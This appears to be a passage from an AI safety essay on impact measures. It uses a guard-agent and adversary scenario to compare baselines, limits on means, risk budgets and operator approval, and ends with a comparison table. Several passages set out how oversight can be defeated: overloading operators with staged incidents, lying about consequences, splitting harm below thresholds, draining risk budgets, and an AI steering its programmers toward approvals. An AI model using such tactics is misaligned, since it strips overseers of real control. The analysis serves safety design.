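Designers could limit the means Guard uses instead of comparing worlds. For example, they could let Guard close two doors and use a fixed amount of electricity, but send nothing over the network. Guard could then close one door whether that saves four machines or eight, and whatever Rival promises to do afterwards. It could also retake stolen machines within the same limits.

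A limit on Guard's means is easier to check than a limit on its power, because what Guard could achieve depends partly on what others would do for it. If Rival promises to obey Guard's every order after a block, blocking makes Guard more powerful, so a penalty on gains in power discourages blocking. Overman and Bayati extend attainable utility by letting designers replace its estimates of future reward with any scoring function. Rival's promise wouldn't affect a function that counted only doors and electricity.

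Small means can still do great harm, however. Wiping three machines may take one command, so Guard runs the errand for +2 without any promise from Rival. Aiming the asteroid laser takes only a pair of coordinates, even if the target is a city. Rival can also do most of the work in a harmful plan and leave Guard only the last keystroke, or stage a raid through three doors when Guard may close only two. Limits on means therefore work best alongside other protections, such as requiring two people to approve a wipe.

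The actuarial scheme described earlier gives an agent a budget of risk. A gate allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its added risk fits the remaining budget. Otherwise the gate blocks the action, refers it to a person, or substitutes a safer one, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. An agent can't reduce the total deducted from one account by splitting an action into smaller ones. But the scheme doesn't automatically prevent an agent from working through a proxy or moving between accounts, so Rival could offer itself as the proxy. Rival could also use up Guard's budget by staging break-ins. If the budget is 10 and each closure of the loading bay uses 0.5, twenty staged break-ins would leave Guard unable to respond to a real one without permission.

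### Sending large impacts to people

Arbital suggests using an impact measure to decide which parts of a plan the operators should review. The measure then only has to catch every large effect, whether good or bad, that the operators don't already know about.

This makes the dilemma less serious, because designers can measure impact against several baselines and have the AI ask for approval if any of the results is large. Suppose Guard must ask before any act with an impact of 2 or more. Rival's promise reduces the errand's impact to 0 under an inaction baseline, but it is still 3 under the starting-state baseline, so Guard asks. If designers instead subtracted the largest penalty from Guard's score, Guard would often leave the warehouse undefended. When Guard asks for approval, an unnecessary question only takes up someone's time, and once the operators approve a block, Guard can go ahead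 without a penalty.

Rival would then target the operators. It could stage so many harmless incidents that they approve requests without reading them, or start a three-minute raid when they need ten minutes to answer. Approving ordinary blocks in advance would avoid this delay, but only for raids the owners expect. Rival could also lie to the operators about a block's consequences, or arrange for Guard to wipe one machine a day, which never reaches the threshold unless the designers keep a running total. Arbital adds that the AI itself might steer its programmers towards approving effects that they shouldn't.

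A human can also provide the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always hands the decision to a person. Kosoy meant this as a standard of performance, but it could also serve as an impact baseline. If a human guard would have blocked the raid, the agent adds no impact by blocking it. But Rival could bribe or frighten the guard, and the baseline would then be to give in.

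Asking people still seems the most promising of these options for rare, large and irreversible acts, because a person can question whether Rival's promise makes sense. It is much less useful for defences that have to work within seconds.

### How the options compare

This table applies each option to the warehouse with β at 1. "Open" means that the manipulation can work.

| Basis for the penalty or limit | Making countermeasures look high-impact | Making harm look like no impact | Faits accomplis | Price |
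|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Resists | Resists | Open before switch-on | Guard obstructs harmless changes |
| Initial inaction | Open | Open | Open, except for thefts that Guard made possible | Guard may undo its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Open | Open | Open | Guard has no reason to undo delayed effects |
| Others' behaviour held fixed | Open to attacks that Rival cannot call off | Resists | Open | Guard can do harm through other people |
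| No-threat baseline | Open to large raids that Rival really wants | Open if Rival fakes a motive | Open | Guard has to judge motives |
| Worst case, all changes counted | Open, even without a promise | Resists | Open | Guard rarely defends anything |
| Worst case, only losses counted | Open if damage after a block is plausible | Resists | Resists | Guard can gain power and avoid shutdown |
| Random choice, 70% starting state | Resists | Open for errands worth more than 2.1 | Open before switch-on | Guard obstructs its owners |
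| Permitted conduct | Resists | Open to acts that the rules allow | Resists if ownership records are good | Designers have to make value judgements |
| Shapley shares | Open with two standby raiders | Open with one promise | Open | Guard escapes part of the penalty for its own damage |
| Limit on means | Open if the defence needs more than the limit | Open, even without a promise | Resists if retaking needs little | Small acts can do unlimited damage |
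| Operator approval | Resists if answers come in time | Resists if any baseline can trigger a question | Resists if operators approve retaking | Rival can overload or deceive the operators |
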